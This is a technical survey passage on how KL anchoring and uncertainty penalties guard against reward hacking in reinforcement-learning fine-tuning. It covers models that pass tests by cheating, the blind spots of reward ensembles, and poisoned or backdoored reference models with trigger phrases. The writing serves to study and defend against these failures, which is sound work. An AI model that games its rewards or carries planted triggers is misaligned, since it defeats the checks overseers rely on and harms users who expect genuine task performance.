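When the anchor is weak or absent, protection against reward hacking depends mainly on the reward. For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek-R1 and DAPO scored answers by fixed rules rather than learned reward models, because policies tend to exploit learned models. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) holds that a checkable reward can be imperfect as long as it is reliable enough that optimizing it improves the real task.

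Checkers can reject a correct answer in an unexpected format, which is why DAPO rewrote its mathematics problems to have whole-number answers. They can also accept a wrong answer, which is more dangerous because optimization favors answers that are scored too highly. DeepSeek-R1's training data included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options each. A model that guesses on a four-option question gets the full reward a quarter of the time, whatever its reasoning. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness was hard to determine.

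Software tests have a similar gap. For some of its programming problems, DeepSeek generated test cases with a language model, removed the cases that correct submissions failed, and kept sets that exposed errors in incorrect submissions. Such tests are good at catching mistakes like the ones in those submissions. A heavily optimized policy may write a program that is wrong in a different way, and that program may pass the tests.

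An ordinary uncertainty penalty would not help, because a fixed checker always gives the same verdict, leaving no disagreement to penalize. Tasks without a simple check face the problem of learned rewards again. For these tasks, DeepSeek trains a single DeepSeek-V4 network both to answer and to grade answers against written criteria. DeepSeek reports robust scoring with few human labels, but a judge that shares a network with the policy may also share its errors.

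### What a weak penalty can prevent

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzes the KL penalty when every answer either passes or fails. Any mixture of passing answers earns the maximum reward, so the reward alone does not determine how often the policy should produce each one. Adding a KL penalty does, because answers with equal rewards then keep their relative proportions from the reference model.

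Suppose a reference model solves a programming problem honestly 9% of the time and passes the tests by cheating 0.01% of the time. Under the best anchored policy, cheating makes up about 0.1% of the passing answers, however small β is. Without a penalty, a policy that always cheats earns as much reward as one that always solves the problem honestly. Training on the model's own samples makes constant cheating less likely, though.

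The protection disappears on problems that the model cannot solve honestly. If cheating is the only way to pass and the reference model cheats 0.01% of the time, the best policy cheats 1.5% of the time when β is 0.2, 69% when β is 0.1 and almost always when β is 0.001. DeepSeek-R1's weight of 0.001 could therefore influence the choice among answers that pass, but at the optimum it would not deter cheating when nothing else passes.

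The forum post *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base* suggests that small policy updates make models less likely to find harmful, unexpected solutions, because training then mostly reinforces strategies that have already worked. It adds that what matters is how much outcomes change, not actions. A commenter replies that the KL penalty mainly keeps sentences natural, and that a model can still reason its way to reward hacking in fluent text. The arithmetic supports this reply. If the decision to cheat depends on one token with a reference probability of 0.1%, choosing it adds 6.9 nats to the KL penalty, which averages less than 0.001 nats per token over a 10,000-token answer.

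### Varying the penalty and applying it selectively

The recipes above give little direct evidence on how the KL weight affects reward hacking. Olmo 3 reports no overoptimization without the penalty, but its developers trained on rewards they could check. The clearest comparison comes from He and colleagues, who trained image generators on two automatic checks, one for whether requested text was legible and one for whether the picture contained the right objects in the right arrangement. The table also gives each model's score on HPSv3, a model of human preferences that was not used in training.

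| | Text check | HPSv3 | Object check | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| β = 0 | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| β = 0.01 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| GARDO, β = 0.04 | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

Without a penalty, the models passed the checks more often but made worse pictures than the original model did. A uniform penalty with β = 0.01 prevented the loss of picture quality but reduced the gain on each check.

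GARDO applies its stronger penalty only to the most uncertain tenth or so of each batch. An image's uncertainty is the share of the batch it beats on the training reward, minus the average share it beats on the two other scores. For example, an image that beats 95% of the batch on legible text, the training reward, but only 20% and 30% on the other scores has an uncertainty of 0.70. GARDO also resets its reference model when the KL divergence passes a threshold or, at the latest, after a set number of steps.

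This combination matched the unpenalized models on both checks and avoided most of the loss in quality, but its HPSv3 score on the object task was still below the original model's. Some of the benefit came from a bonus for varied images. Without that bonus, the two HPSv3 scores were 9.22 and 8.61.

The uniform penalty also made it harder for models to learn new abilities. He et al. trained models to draw up to nine objects and then asked them to draw ten. Accuracy was 9% with a penalty weight of β = 0.04, 27% with β = 0.01, 28% with no penalty and 38% with GARDO.

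Language-model researchers have proposed other rules for where the anchor should apply. APO weakens it for correct answers to difficult problems, so that the model can learn solutions the reference rarely finds. But if the checker is flawed, a rare passing answer to a difficult problem may well be an exploit, and APO would weaken the anchor where it was needed. *SPOGW* (2025), which trains models to design workflows, argues for anchoring only the better answers, because staying close to the reference's poor answers has no value. That rule would restrain successful exploits and good new solutions equally.

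GARDO can distinguish the two cases only if its other scores reveal the exploit. For a coding model, the cheating program would have to fail a second check, such as a set of tests not used in the reward.

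## When one method can replace the other

Developers who weaken the KL penalty need to know whether an uncertainty penalty can replace it, and those without good uncertainty estimates need to know whether a KL penalty is enough. The two methods are closely connected mathematically. A KL penalty produces the policy a pessimist would choose against a certain set of possible reward errors, and a pessimistic average over uncertain rewards produces the usual uncertainty penalties. But β and the reference policy, not the data, determine which errors the KL penalty guards against. A strong anchor can make an uncertainty penalty unnecessary, but replacing the uncertainty penalty with a weak anchor may take an impossible amount of data or fail altogether.

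### The adversary behind a KL penalty

Buckman and colleagues showed that a distance penalty is an upper bound on an uncertainty penalty. Other researchers obtained an exact equality by imagining an adversary who alters the rewards and is penalized more for larger changes. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) proves that, for a broad class of penalties on the policy, the policy that maximizes the penalized reward is also optimal without that penalty for the worst reward this adversary would choose. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) works out which changes the adversary can make when the policy penalty is a KL penalty.

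Take a single decision, and let c(a) be the amount by which the adversary lowers the estimated reward of action a. A negative c(a) raises it. The adversary may choose any set of cuts that satisfies

Σ_a π_ref(a) · exp(c(a)/β) ≤ 1.

For any policy π and any permitted cuts, Jensen's inequality gives

E_π[c] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · Σ_a π(a) · ln[π_ref(a) · exp(c(a)/β) / π(a)] ≤ β · ln Σ_a π_ref(a) · exp(c(a)/β) ≤ 0.

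Permitted cuts can therefore cost the policy at most β · KL on average. The cuts c(a) = β · ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)) satisfy the condition and cost exactly that much, so

E_π[r̂] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = min over permitted cuts of E_π[r̂ − c].

The usual anchored method maximizes the left side, and pessimism maximizes the right side. If the real errors in r̂ are among the permitted cuts, the policy's true average reward is at least the value of the anchored objective.

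The table applies this to the three-action example with β = 0.5, where the anchored policy takes the bad action, C, 16% of the time.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated reward | 0.5 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Adversary's cut | −0.11 | 0.09 | 1.39 |
| Reward after the cut | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Real overestimate | 0 | 0 | 7 |

After the cuts, all three actions are worth the same. Brekelmans and colleagues relate this to a property of equilibria in game theory, where a player who mixes several actions must be indifferent among them. This equality is also why a fixed penalty can't reproduce an anchor. If a developer subtracted these three cuts from the estimates and removed the anchor, every policy would look equally good, including one that always takes C. The equality holds only because the adversary responds to each policy with different cuts.

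### Why the adversary's errors may not be the real ones

In the example, the real error on C is 7, but the adversary can't lower C's reward by more than β · ln(1/π_ref(C)), which is 2.3. A larger β would raise this limit but wouldn't solve the problem. By Jensen's inequality, permitted cuts can't lower the reference policy's average reward, so the adversary has to raise some rewards to lower others. The real errors lower that average by 0.07, so they are outside the permitted set for every β.

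A weaker guarantee covers errors of any size. If the reward of action a is overestimated by e(a), the policy's true reward is at least the anchored objective minus a correction of β · ln Σ_a π_ref(a) · exp(e(a)/β). With β = 0.5, the correction is 4.7, so the policy is guaranteed to earn only at least −4.1, though it actually earns −0.37. As β grows, the correction shrinks toward 0.07 and the guarantee approaches 0.465, the reward for imitating the reference.

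As with the distance penalty in the gridworld, more data would not shrink the permitted cuts.

Brekelmans and colleagues computed the adversary's choices in a gridworld where an agent earned 5 for reaching a pill and lost 1 for stepping in water. Next to the pill, the adversary lowered the reward for moving toward it and raised the reward for moving toward the water. Stronger regularization protected the agent against larger reward cuts, but it also lowered the value of the objective.

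Changing the distance changes the adversary. Under a penalty of (β/2) · χ², the cut grows with the density ratio instead of its logarithm, so the penalty guards against larger errors on rare actions. For the anchored policy in the table, the cut on C would be about 7.0, which happens to match the real error.

### From uncertain rewards to an uncertainty penalty

Hahami and colleagues start from the other side. They replace the reward model's single score with a probability distribution p over the rewards an answer might deserve. An adversary may swap p for a worse distribution, but pays b times the KL divergence of the new distribution from p. The answer's reward then becomes

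r̃ = −b · ln E_p[exp(−r/b)].

If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average of exp(−r/b) is exp(−μ/b + σ²/(2b²)), so

r̃ = μ − σ²/(2b).

With a variance weight of 1/(2b), this is the mean-minus-variance rule that Coste and colleagues used with ensembles. Their other two rules are limits of the same formula. As b grows, the adversary can change less and r̃ approaches the mean. As b approaches zero, r̃ approaches the lowest score in the ensemble.

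For distributions that are not normal, the variance rule can be too pessimistic because it drops the later terms of a series. In the earlier example with one score of 4 and four scores of 0.5, the full formula with b = 1 gives 0.72, while the variance rule gives 0.22, which is lower than any of the five scores.

The derivation also shows a risk in treating the KL-regularized objective as Bayesian inference, as Korbak and colleagues do. Under that interpretation, simply averaging over uncertain rewards flips the sign of the correction. The effective reward of a normally distributed estimate becomes μ + σ²/(2β), so uncertainty makes an action more attractive. In the three-action example with β = 0.5, C's effective reward would be 6 and the anchored policy would choose it 99.8% of the time. With the pessimistic sign and b = 0.5, C's effective reward is −2 and its probability is below 0.01%.

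Hahami and colleagues set b equal to the KL weight β for simplicity, but note that the two can differ. When they are equal, the weight on the variance is 1/(2β), so the uncertainty penalty takes over as the anchor weakens. Coste and colleagues needed β = 0.2 for a single reward model and β = 0.01 for an ensemble, which would give variance weights of 2.5 and 50.

No experiment in that paper tests this rule, and at a weight of 50 it would need very accurate uncertainty estimates. With five reward models, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71%. If the true variance is 0.02, the penalty should be 1.0 but could easily come out as 0.3 or 1.7. The usual training labels also make calibration harder because they record only which answer won, so an answer that 51% of people prefer gets the same label as one that 99% prefer. Hahami and colleagues recommend keeping a record of how confident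 the annotators were and using a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities.

### Pessimism as a supervised loss

An ordinary supervised loss can also work as pessimism. Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, consider a set S of plausible reward models and look for the policy that maximizes

min over r in S of { E_π[r] − E_ref[r] } − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

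Here E_ref is the average over the reference policy's answers. Subtracting it prevents a reward model from affecting the result just by scoring every answer lower.

Each reward r has a best anchored policy π_r, and Z_r is the constant that makes that policy's probabilities add up to 1. The objective's highest value for r is β · ln Z_r − E_ref[r], which equals β · KL(π_ref ‖ π_r). If the maximum and minimum can be swapped, the pessimistic policy is the π_r with the smallest KL(π_ref ‖ π_r). This is the forward KL divergence, which averages over the reference policy's answers instead of the new policy's.

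Forward KL equals a constant minus the average log-probability that the policy assigns to answers sampled from the reference model. Reducing it trains the policy to reproduce those answers, as supervised fine-tuning does. Fisch and colleagues prove that adding forward KL to a loss that fits the policy to a reward model makes the result pessimistic over all rewards close to that model. Adding it to the DPO loss gives pessimism over all rewards that explain the human comparisons nearly as well as the best one.

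Fisch and colleagues state the main result for a finite list of reward models, but swapping the maximum and minimum requires the set S to contain every weighted average of its members. Suppose there are two answers and the reference policy gives each half the time. One reward model scores the first answer +1 and the second −1, and the other model does the reverse. The pessimistic policy is then the reference policy, which is optimal for the average of the two models but not for either one alone.

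The choice of S matters even when the theorem applies. If S is too small, it may contain no good approximation to the true reward. If it is too large, every departure from the reference will score lower under some member of S, so the policy will barely move.

To test the method, Fisch and colleagues trained policies to summarize Reddit posts. They labeled the comparisons with a reward model that they treated as the truth. This model somewhat favored longer summaries. They then selected sets of 30,000 comparisons in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time, depending on the set. They compared DPO with several alternatives, including policies fitted to a separately trained reward model and policies fitted to an ensemble of five reward models, each trained on data with a different preference for length.

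When the shorter summary was preferred in at least half of the training comparisons, every method that fitted a reward model beat DPO, and the ensemble generally did best. Adding only the supervised loss to DPO gave it no advantage over those methods. An ensemble of checkpoints from a single training run didn't help either. The successful ensemble worked because the researchers knew which bias to vary. When the training data favored short summaries, the policy usually followed reward models that had learned to favor long ones.

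### Why χ² needs less coverage than KL

The equivalences above hold for any amount of data. Other theoretical work studies how many observations a program needs, and whether an anchored policy also needs an uncertainty penalty. These papers usually evaluate a policy by the regularized objective, which is its true average reward minus the anchoring penalty, and count the observations needed to come within ε of the best possible value.

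*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and data from the reference policy. It proves that whether anchoring can replace an uncertainty penalty depends on how distance from the reference policy is measured. Under a χ² penalty, a program can use the estimated rewards without subtracting anything for uncertainty. It needs on the order of 1/(βε) observations, times a factor for the number of candidate reward functions, whether or not the data cover the best policy. Under a KL penalty, the number of observations also has to grow with how poorly the data cover the best anchored policy, and the paper's method subtracts an uncertainty penalty.

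The difference arises because the two bounds average the squared reward error over different actions. Under χ², the shortfall is at most 1/β times the average over the reference policy's actions, which is the error that data from the reference reduce. Under KL, the average is over the actions of a policy that lies between the learned one and the best one, and that policy may take overrated actions far more often than the reference does. In the three-action example, the average squared error is 0.49 under the reference but 7.9 under the anchored policy with β = 0.5.

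Pessimism fixes this problem for KL. If no estimate is too high, the proof can replace the in-between policy with the best anchored policy, so the data only need to cover that policy.

A χ² penalty rises faster than a KL penalty at large density ratios. The χ² penalty's curvature is constant, while the KL penalty's curvature at a ratio of 16 is a sixteenth of its curvature at a ratio of 1. In tests on images of handwritten digits, the performance gap between an even reference policy and a lopsided one closed sooner under χ² than under KL.

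Forward KL, the basis of the supervised loss, curves even less than ordinary KL at high density ratios. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* that the result for χ² does not extend to forward KL. Their method combines forward KL with an uncertainty penalty and assumes that the data cover the best policy. Forward KL also stays finite if a policy takes actions that the reference never takes, so it doesn't rule out those actions as ordinary KL does.

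### When greedy estimates are enough

A KL penalty can work without an uncertainty penalty, but the guarantee may require far more data. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied programs that learn from human comparisons and use the estimated reward as it is, which they call greedy sampling. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every policy that could be optimal has density ratios to the reference policy between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β), where β is the strength of the KL penalty. Data that cover the reference policy therefore cover all of these policies to some degree, so the greedy estimate succeeds with enough data.

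The guarantees weaken exponentially as the range of the rewards divided by β increases. When the program can keep collecting comparisons, the limit on its total regret includes a factor of e^(1/β), which is about 148 when β is 0.2. With a fixed dataset, the factor in the guarantee is larger, at e^(2/β + 1).

| β | Largest density ratio | Factor in the fixed-data guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 20 |
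| 0.5 | 7.4 | 148 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 60,000 |
| 0.05 | 5 × 10⁸ | 6 × 10¹⁷ |

These factors and a further factor of 6/β multiply the number of comparisons in the guarantee. When human preferences don't follow from any single reward, as when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the fixed-data guarantee includes a term of e^(8/β), which is about 2 × 10¹⁷ at β = 0.2.

A guarantee of this kind gives a sufficient number of comparisons, but a program may need far fewer. In simulations with six actions, Wu and colleagues found that greedy sampling accumulated only slightly more regret than methods that deliberately explore. But the simulations collected new data throughout and used β = 1, where the exponential factor is small.

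The guarantee is weaker for longer tasks. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (Hao, Jiang and Qiu, 2026) analyzes tasks of H steps with a reward of up to 1 at each step. Without an uncertainty penalty, its upper bound on the amount of data needed includes a factor of e^(H(H+1)/β), which is about 10¹³ for five steps and β = 1. Adding the penalty removes this factor.

### A case where the greedy estimate fails

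*Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) showed that the greedy estimate can fail when β is small, so the exponential factors are not just a weakness of the proofs. In Liu's example, the program makes one choice, which leads either to a good state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step or to a bad state that gives no reward. The reference policy takes a main action half the time, and this action leads to the good state with probability 3/4. The rest of the time, the reference policy picks one of many rare actions, each of which leads to the good state with probability 1/2.

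Liu uses so many rare actions that the dataset contains, on average, only half an observation of each. About 15% of them appear exactly once and happen to reach the good state. The greedy program estimates that these actions always succeed, while its estimate for the main action stays close to 3/4.

The theorem requires β to be at most about 1/35 of the value of reaching the good state, and smaller still for large datasets. The program then puts at least half of its probability on the lucky rare actions, while the best anchored policy would take rare actions less than 0.02% of the time. The program's expected shortfall is at least 9% of the value of reaching the good state. A program that subtracts an uncertainty penalty avoids this mistake, and its shortfall approaches zero as the dataset grows.

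This does not contradict the guarantee from Wu and colleagues, which includes a factor of about 10³¹ if the good state is worth 1 and β is 1/35. In Liu's example, new rare actions also keep appearing as the dataset grows. With a fixed number of actions, the greedy program would eventually learn which ones are good. Language models resemble Liu's example because they have far more possible answers than comparisons to learn from. Unlike in Liu's example, a reward model can use what it learned from one answer to judge similar ones.

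When β is large, the penalty may be unnecessary or even harmful. In one of Liu's simulations, β was eight times the effective length of the task, and the greedy program lost less than either of two versions with an uncertainty penalty. Liu leaves open whether pessimism is ever needed at such values.

### What success on the regularized objective means

A policy can come close to the best regularized value and still fall well short of the highest true reward. With rewards between 0 and 1, copying the reference policy falls short of the best KL-regularized value by at most 1/(8β). At β = 10, a program could therefore come within 0.0125 of that value without any data. Liu acknowledges that at the sample sizes in the simulations, the proven limits on the shortfall were larger than the loss from returning the reference policy.

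The coverage requirement also applies again when a developer wants a high true reward. Suppose the developer wants to come within ε of the true reward of a good policy whose χ² divergence from the reference is D. The penalty on that policy is (β/2) · D, so β must be at most ε/D to keep the penalty within half of ε. The number of observations needed grows as 1/(βε), and therefore as D/ε² when β is set to that limit. For ε = 0.01 and D = 9, the developer would need about 180,000 observations, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, compared with 200 if β could stay at 1. The true-reward guarantee for χPO, which combines χ² with KL, also depends on coverage.

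A proof that greedy estimation works does not show that a policy is safe. All these sample-size results assume that the true reward or preference is among the candidates the program considers, and that the observations are noisy but unbiased measurements of it. If annotators consistently prefer confident mistakes, collecting more of their comparisons will only narrow the estimate around the wrong reward. The results also concern averages. With rewards between 0 and 1, an average shortfall of 0.001 could mean slightly worse answers every time or a one-in-a-thousand chance of the worst possible outcome.

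### Conditions for each replacement

A KL penalty can replace an uncertainty penalty if the data come from the reference policy and β is at least comparable to the range of the rewards. Published training recipes are far from meeting the condition on β. DeepSeek-R1 used a β of 0.001 with rewards of mostly 0 or 1, so the reward range was 1,000 times β, which is too large for any guarantee for greedy estimates to be useful. The source of the data matters because a KL penalty toward one policy doesn't keep the program near data from another. Hao and colleagues allow the data to come from a policy other than the reference, but they separately assume that the data cover the best anchored policy.

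A χ² penalty can replace an uncertainty penalty at smaller values of β, though the amount of data needed still grows as 1/β. The replacement also requires data from the reference, and the developer must accept a policy close to the best one under the χ² penalty.

An uncertainty penalty can replace an anchor if the lowered estimates are valid for every action that optimization might reach and the data cover at least one good policy. A language model trained this way may still need a weak anchor to keep its answers varied.

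A supervised loss can replace an explicit search for the worst plausible reward if the example answers come from the reference policy and the implied set of rewards includes a good approximation to the true one. Developers control the size of this set only indirectly, through the weight on the loss. As the weight increases, the policy comes closer to imitating the reference.

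## When both methods fail together

Anchoring fails when the reference policy behaves badly, and an uncertainty penalty fails when the models agree on a wrong estimate. Using both methods helps if these failures happen separately, but a single flaw in the data or the models can cause both. Most of the evidence is about possible causes, such as biases that reward models inherit from pretraining and ensembles that stay confident far from their training data. There is less evidence on how often the two methods fail together.

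### The three actions again

In the original example, the reference takes the bad action C 1% of the time, and the estimate of C's reward has a standard deviation of 2.0. Suppose instead the models wrongly agree on C, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Or suppose the reference takes C 30% of the time, while A and B keep their relative proportions. C still has an estimated reward of 2.0 and a true reward of −5. The table gives the probability of C and, in parentheses, the average true reward.

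| | Anchoring, β = 0.5 | Penalty, k = 1 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 16% (−0.37) | 0% (0.70) | 0.4% (0.51) |
| Models agree on C | 16% (−0.37) | 100% (−5.00) | 16% (−0.33) |
| Reference takes C 30% of the time | 89% (−4.40) | 0% (0.70) | 14% (−0.23) |
| Both changes | 89% (−4.40) | 100% (−5.00) | 89% (−4.37) |

With both changes, raising β or k helps little. A larger β can at best return the policy to the reference, which now earns −1.14. B and C have the same standard deviation, so no value of k ranks B above C, and A ranks above C only when k exceeds 50.

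Changing one number at a time is also somewhat artificial. If the reference imitates people who took C 30% of the time, the data contain many results of C, and models trained on them will usually agree about its reward. If the reward labels are accurate, the models will agree on −5 and the problem disappears. But if the people who label the results can't see the harm, C will be common under the reference and the models will agree on a reward that is too high.

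### A common origin for the reference and the reward

Developers usually build both the reference policy and the reward model from pretrained language models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. Each model scored possible one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships, such as "love", lower. The original language models already showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words.

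The researchers then trained new reward models from both families on the same 77,000 human comparisons. The gap narrowed early in training but never closed. Larger datasets helped, and it seemed to take about 100,000 comparisons to offset the difference between Gemma and Llama. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000.

An anchored policy multiplies such biases together. Suppose pretraining doubles the odds that the reference gives a certain answer, and a reward model from the same family overrates that answer by 0.5. With β = 0.5, the anchored policy's odds are 2 × e, or about 5.4 times what they should be. An ensemble of reward models from that family would share most of the error, so an uncertainty penalty would remove little of it. Christian and colleagues conclude that regularization toward the base model solves only half of the problem, because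 the reward carries the base model's biases too. Their evidence shows that the biases have a common origin, but it concerns one-word answers and mostly harmless values, so it doesn't show that both methods fail together in a harmful way.

Using models from different companies may not make their errors independent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions, and their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. The paper suggests overlapping training data as one cause. Unlikely events also contribute, because when one happens, every sensible forecaster errs in the same direction.

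*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) converts correlations like these into an equivalent number of independent forecasters. Its figures fit the formula N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of forecasters and ρ is the average correlation of their errors. Ten agents running on the same model had a correlation of 0.68 and were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. By this formula, three models with a correlation of 0.78 are equivalent to about 1.2.

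### Models that cannot represent the truth

Both methods can also fail because their models leave out the same fact. Suppose trusted doctors give a third of their patients drug 1, a third drug 2 and a third neither. They never give both, because the combination is dangerous. The reward is 1 for either drug alone, 0 for no treatment and −5 for the combination.

An imitator that treats the two prescriptions as independent decisions will give both drugs to one patient in nine. A reward model that adds the drugs' effects will predict a reward of 2 for the combination. Every member of an ensemble of these models will make the same prediction, and more data of the same kind will only make them agree more closely. A policy with an uncertainty penalty will then always prescribe both drugs, and an anchored policy with β = 0.5 will do so 62% of the time.

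*Embedded Agency* describes the general problem that arises when none of the hypotheses a Bayesian program considers is true. The program can still predict nearly as well as the best of them, but its probabilities may be badly calibrated, and its estimates of averages can be arbitrarily wrong. A 95% confidence level then guarantees nothing about how often the program is right.

Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, found a real case of false agreement. Graph neural networks make predictions about each point in a network by combining information from its neighbors. On a road network, an ensemble of five of these models predicted traffic speeds with a typical error of 13.6, compared with 16.4 for a constant guess. On a measure that also penalizes false confidence, where lower is better, the ensemble scored 2.39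 and the constant guess 1.37. The ensemble's stated uncertainty was low almost everywhere. A Gaussian process, a statistical method whose uncertainty increased away from the data, scored 0.98.

On the other datasets, the ensembles beat a constant guess but were only slightly better than a single network. Ensembles of ten gave nearly the same results, and the gains were no larger when the test data differed from the training data. Vieira and colleagues link the false agreement to the way every network in the ensemble smooths information across neighbors.

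Ensembles work better in other settings. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, describes them as the standard method and cites benchmarks in which they detected unfamiliar inputs better than approximate Bayesian methods did. In *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (2026), three independently trained generative models agreed on valid requests and disagreed on requests outside the data. But ensemble members usually disagree because they start from different random weights, as *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) points out, and varying those weights cannot reveal an error that the data or architecture imposes on every member.

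*RewardUQ* (2026) compared several ways to estimate the uncertainty of reward models and tested them on a different set of comparisons from the one used in training. No method was consistently best. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which the paper attributes to their greater overconfidence. The tests did not include reinforcement learning.

### How shared targets turn pessimism into optimism

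The members of an ensemble can also lose their independence during training. Many offline methods compute one cautious target, such as the mean of the critics' estimates minus their standard deviation, and train every critic on it. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) proved that sharing a target in this way can turn the uncertainty penalty into a bonus.

Their proof covers very wide networks that differ only in their starting weights. Let e be the random differences that these weights leave in the critics' estimates for each recorded next state. Let C describe how strongly fitting each recorded action changes those estimates, and let B = 1 + γC + γ²C² + …, which carries effects from later steps back to earlier ones. The total penalty is then

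- with a separate target for each critic: the standard deviation of B·e
- with a shared target: B times the standard deviation of e

A standard deviation can't be negative, so separate targets always give a penalty of at least zero. Shared targets can give a negative penalty because B can have negative entries. Suppose one row of B puts weights of 1 and −0.8 on two estimates with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2. The shared-target penalty is 0.1 − 0.16 = −0.06, so the estimate that was meant to be cautious ends up above the average. With separate targets and independent differences, the penalty is 0.19.

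This did not require an unusual dataset. Ghasemipour and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with random data and excluded those in which the calculation could diverge. In 221 of the remaining simulations, at least one estimate received a bonus.

The choice of target also mattered on the robot benchmarks. In AntMaze, methods with shared targets failed completely with both 4 and 64 critics. The researchers' own method, MSG, differs from them by only two lines of code, but with 64 critics and separate targets it scored 72.6 and 71.4 on the two datasets from the largest maze. Shared targets may also explain why SAC-N and EDAC scored zero in AntMaze, since both train their critics on a shared minimum.

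Separate targets cannot make up for information missing from the data. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that with narrow data, such as recordings of experts only, their method could need an extra term that lowers the values of actions outside the data, as CQL does. This term helps when the recorded behavior is good, but it keeps the policy close to the recorded behavior even when that behavior is bad.

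### Good behavior from wrong rewards

The quality of the recorded behavior can matter more than the reward. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) replaced the rewards in existing datasets with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. Pessimistic methods trained on these wrong rewards often still produced good policies. On Hopper data, some of these policies did better than policies trained on the true reward.

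In a gridworld example, the true reward is +1 for reaching a key and −1 for touching lava. Recording stopped early whenever the agent touched lava, while an agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. A pessimistic method assigns the lowest possible value to whatever follows the end of a recording, so it prefers behavior that leads to long recordings, which in these data means avoiding lava and reaching the key. The agent solved the task with any of the three wrong rewards, while plain imitation failed.

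Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic method approximately solves the problem of maximizing the given reward while staying within the data over the long term. The resulting policy is good if either the reward is correct or the data are favorably biased, meaning that any policy that stays within the data and does well on the given reward also does well on the true one. Their definition of pessimism includes penalties on distance from the data, so the finding applies to both methods in this comparison.

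They trained about 16,000 agents with five methods, and the results depended on the data as the theory predicts. In Hopper and Walker2d, a fall ends the recording, so longer recordings had higher true rewards on most datasets, and wrong rewards often did little harm. In HalfCheetah, where every recording has 1,000 steps, policies trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than the recorded behavior. The reward mattered more when the data were varied, because agents then had many ways to stay within the recorded states. CQL was less robust than the most pessimistic methods and failed almost completely on Walker2d with wrong rewards.

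### Harmful data and contaminated references

Harmful data can make both methods fail even when the reward is correct. Suppose a company records sales calls until the customer hangs up. Honest calls last 3 minutes and earn 1 per minute, while misleading calls last 10 minutes and earn 0.5 per minute. Honest calls also bring repeat business worth 4, which the recordings don't include. An honest call is therefore worth 7 and a misleading call 5, but a method that assigns zero to everything after the recording values the honest call at only 3 and so favors misleading customers. If most of the recorded calls are misleading, an anchor favors the same behavior.

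Li and colleagues did not run this kind of experiment, but they warn that societal biases in a dataset may persist even after someone relabels it with a different reward. They also caution that a correct reward may not produce the right behavior if the data are biased against what the user wants.

Anchoring to a clean reference model can reduce the harm from contaminated training data. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) fine-tuned a model on data that taught it to give malicious responses. As the weight of a KL penalty toward the original model increased from 0 to 5, the rate of misaligned responses fell from 29.6% to 3.6%, but accuracy on the intended task also fell, from 99.9% to 87.6%. Weak penalties may achieve little, as in *Hail to the Thief* (2025), where KL weights of 0.01 and 0.1 gave minimal protection when some participants in a shared training run supplied poisoned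 answers.

The defense depends on the original model being aligned. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), which uses the same kind of penalty, states this assumption. It can already be false after pretraining. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data was enough to plant unwanted behavior in models with 7 billion parameters. One poisoned model recommended a particular brand of printer, and another repeated its 50-token prompt verbatim when the prompt contained a trigger phrase.

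A KL penalty toward such a model helps preserve the planted behavior. For example, a trigger might make the reference model give a harmful answer 99% of the time. With β = 0.5, the anchored policy still gives that answer 1% of the time when the harmful answer's reward is 4.6 points lower than the alternative's. If no training prompt contains the trigger, the harmful answer never gets a score, so neither the reward nor an uncertainty penalty can discourage it.

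A model can also become more misaligned when only a small share of its training data is bad. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) trained a model on examples of reward hacking, with a prompt that made passing the grading script the only goal. The model gave misaligned responses to that prompt 4.3% of the time before training, 6.7% after training on those examples alone, and 15.7% when the examples made up only 20% of the data and the rest was clean.

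### Situations with no safe action

Both methods choose among the available actions, so neither can prevent harm when every action is harmful. Pessimism's guarantee limits how much worse the chosen action is than the alternatives. If the best action is worth −4, even perfect estimates lead to −4. An anchor keeps the policy near what the demonstrators usually did, which may be even worse in a situation they never faced.

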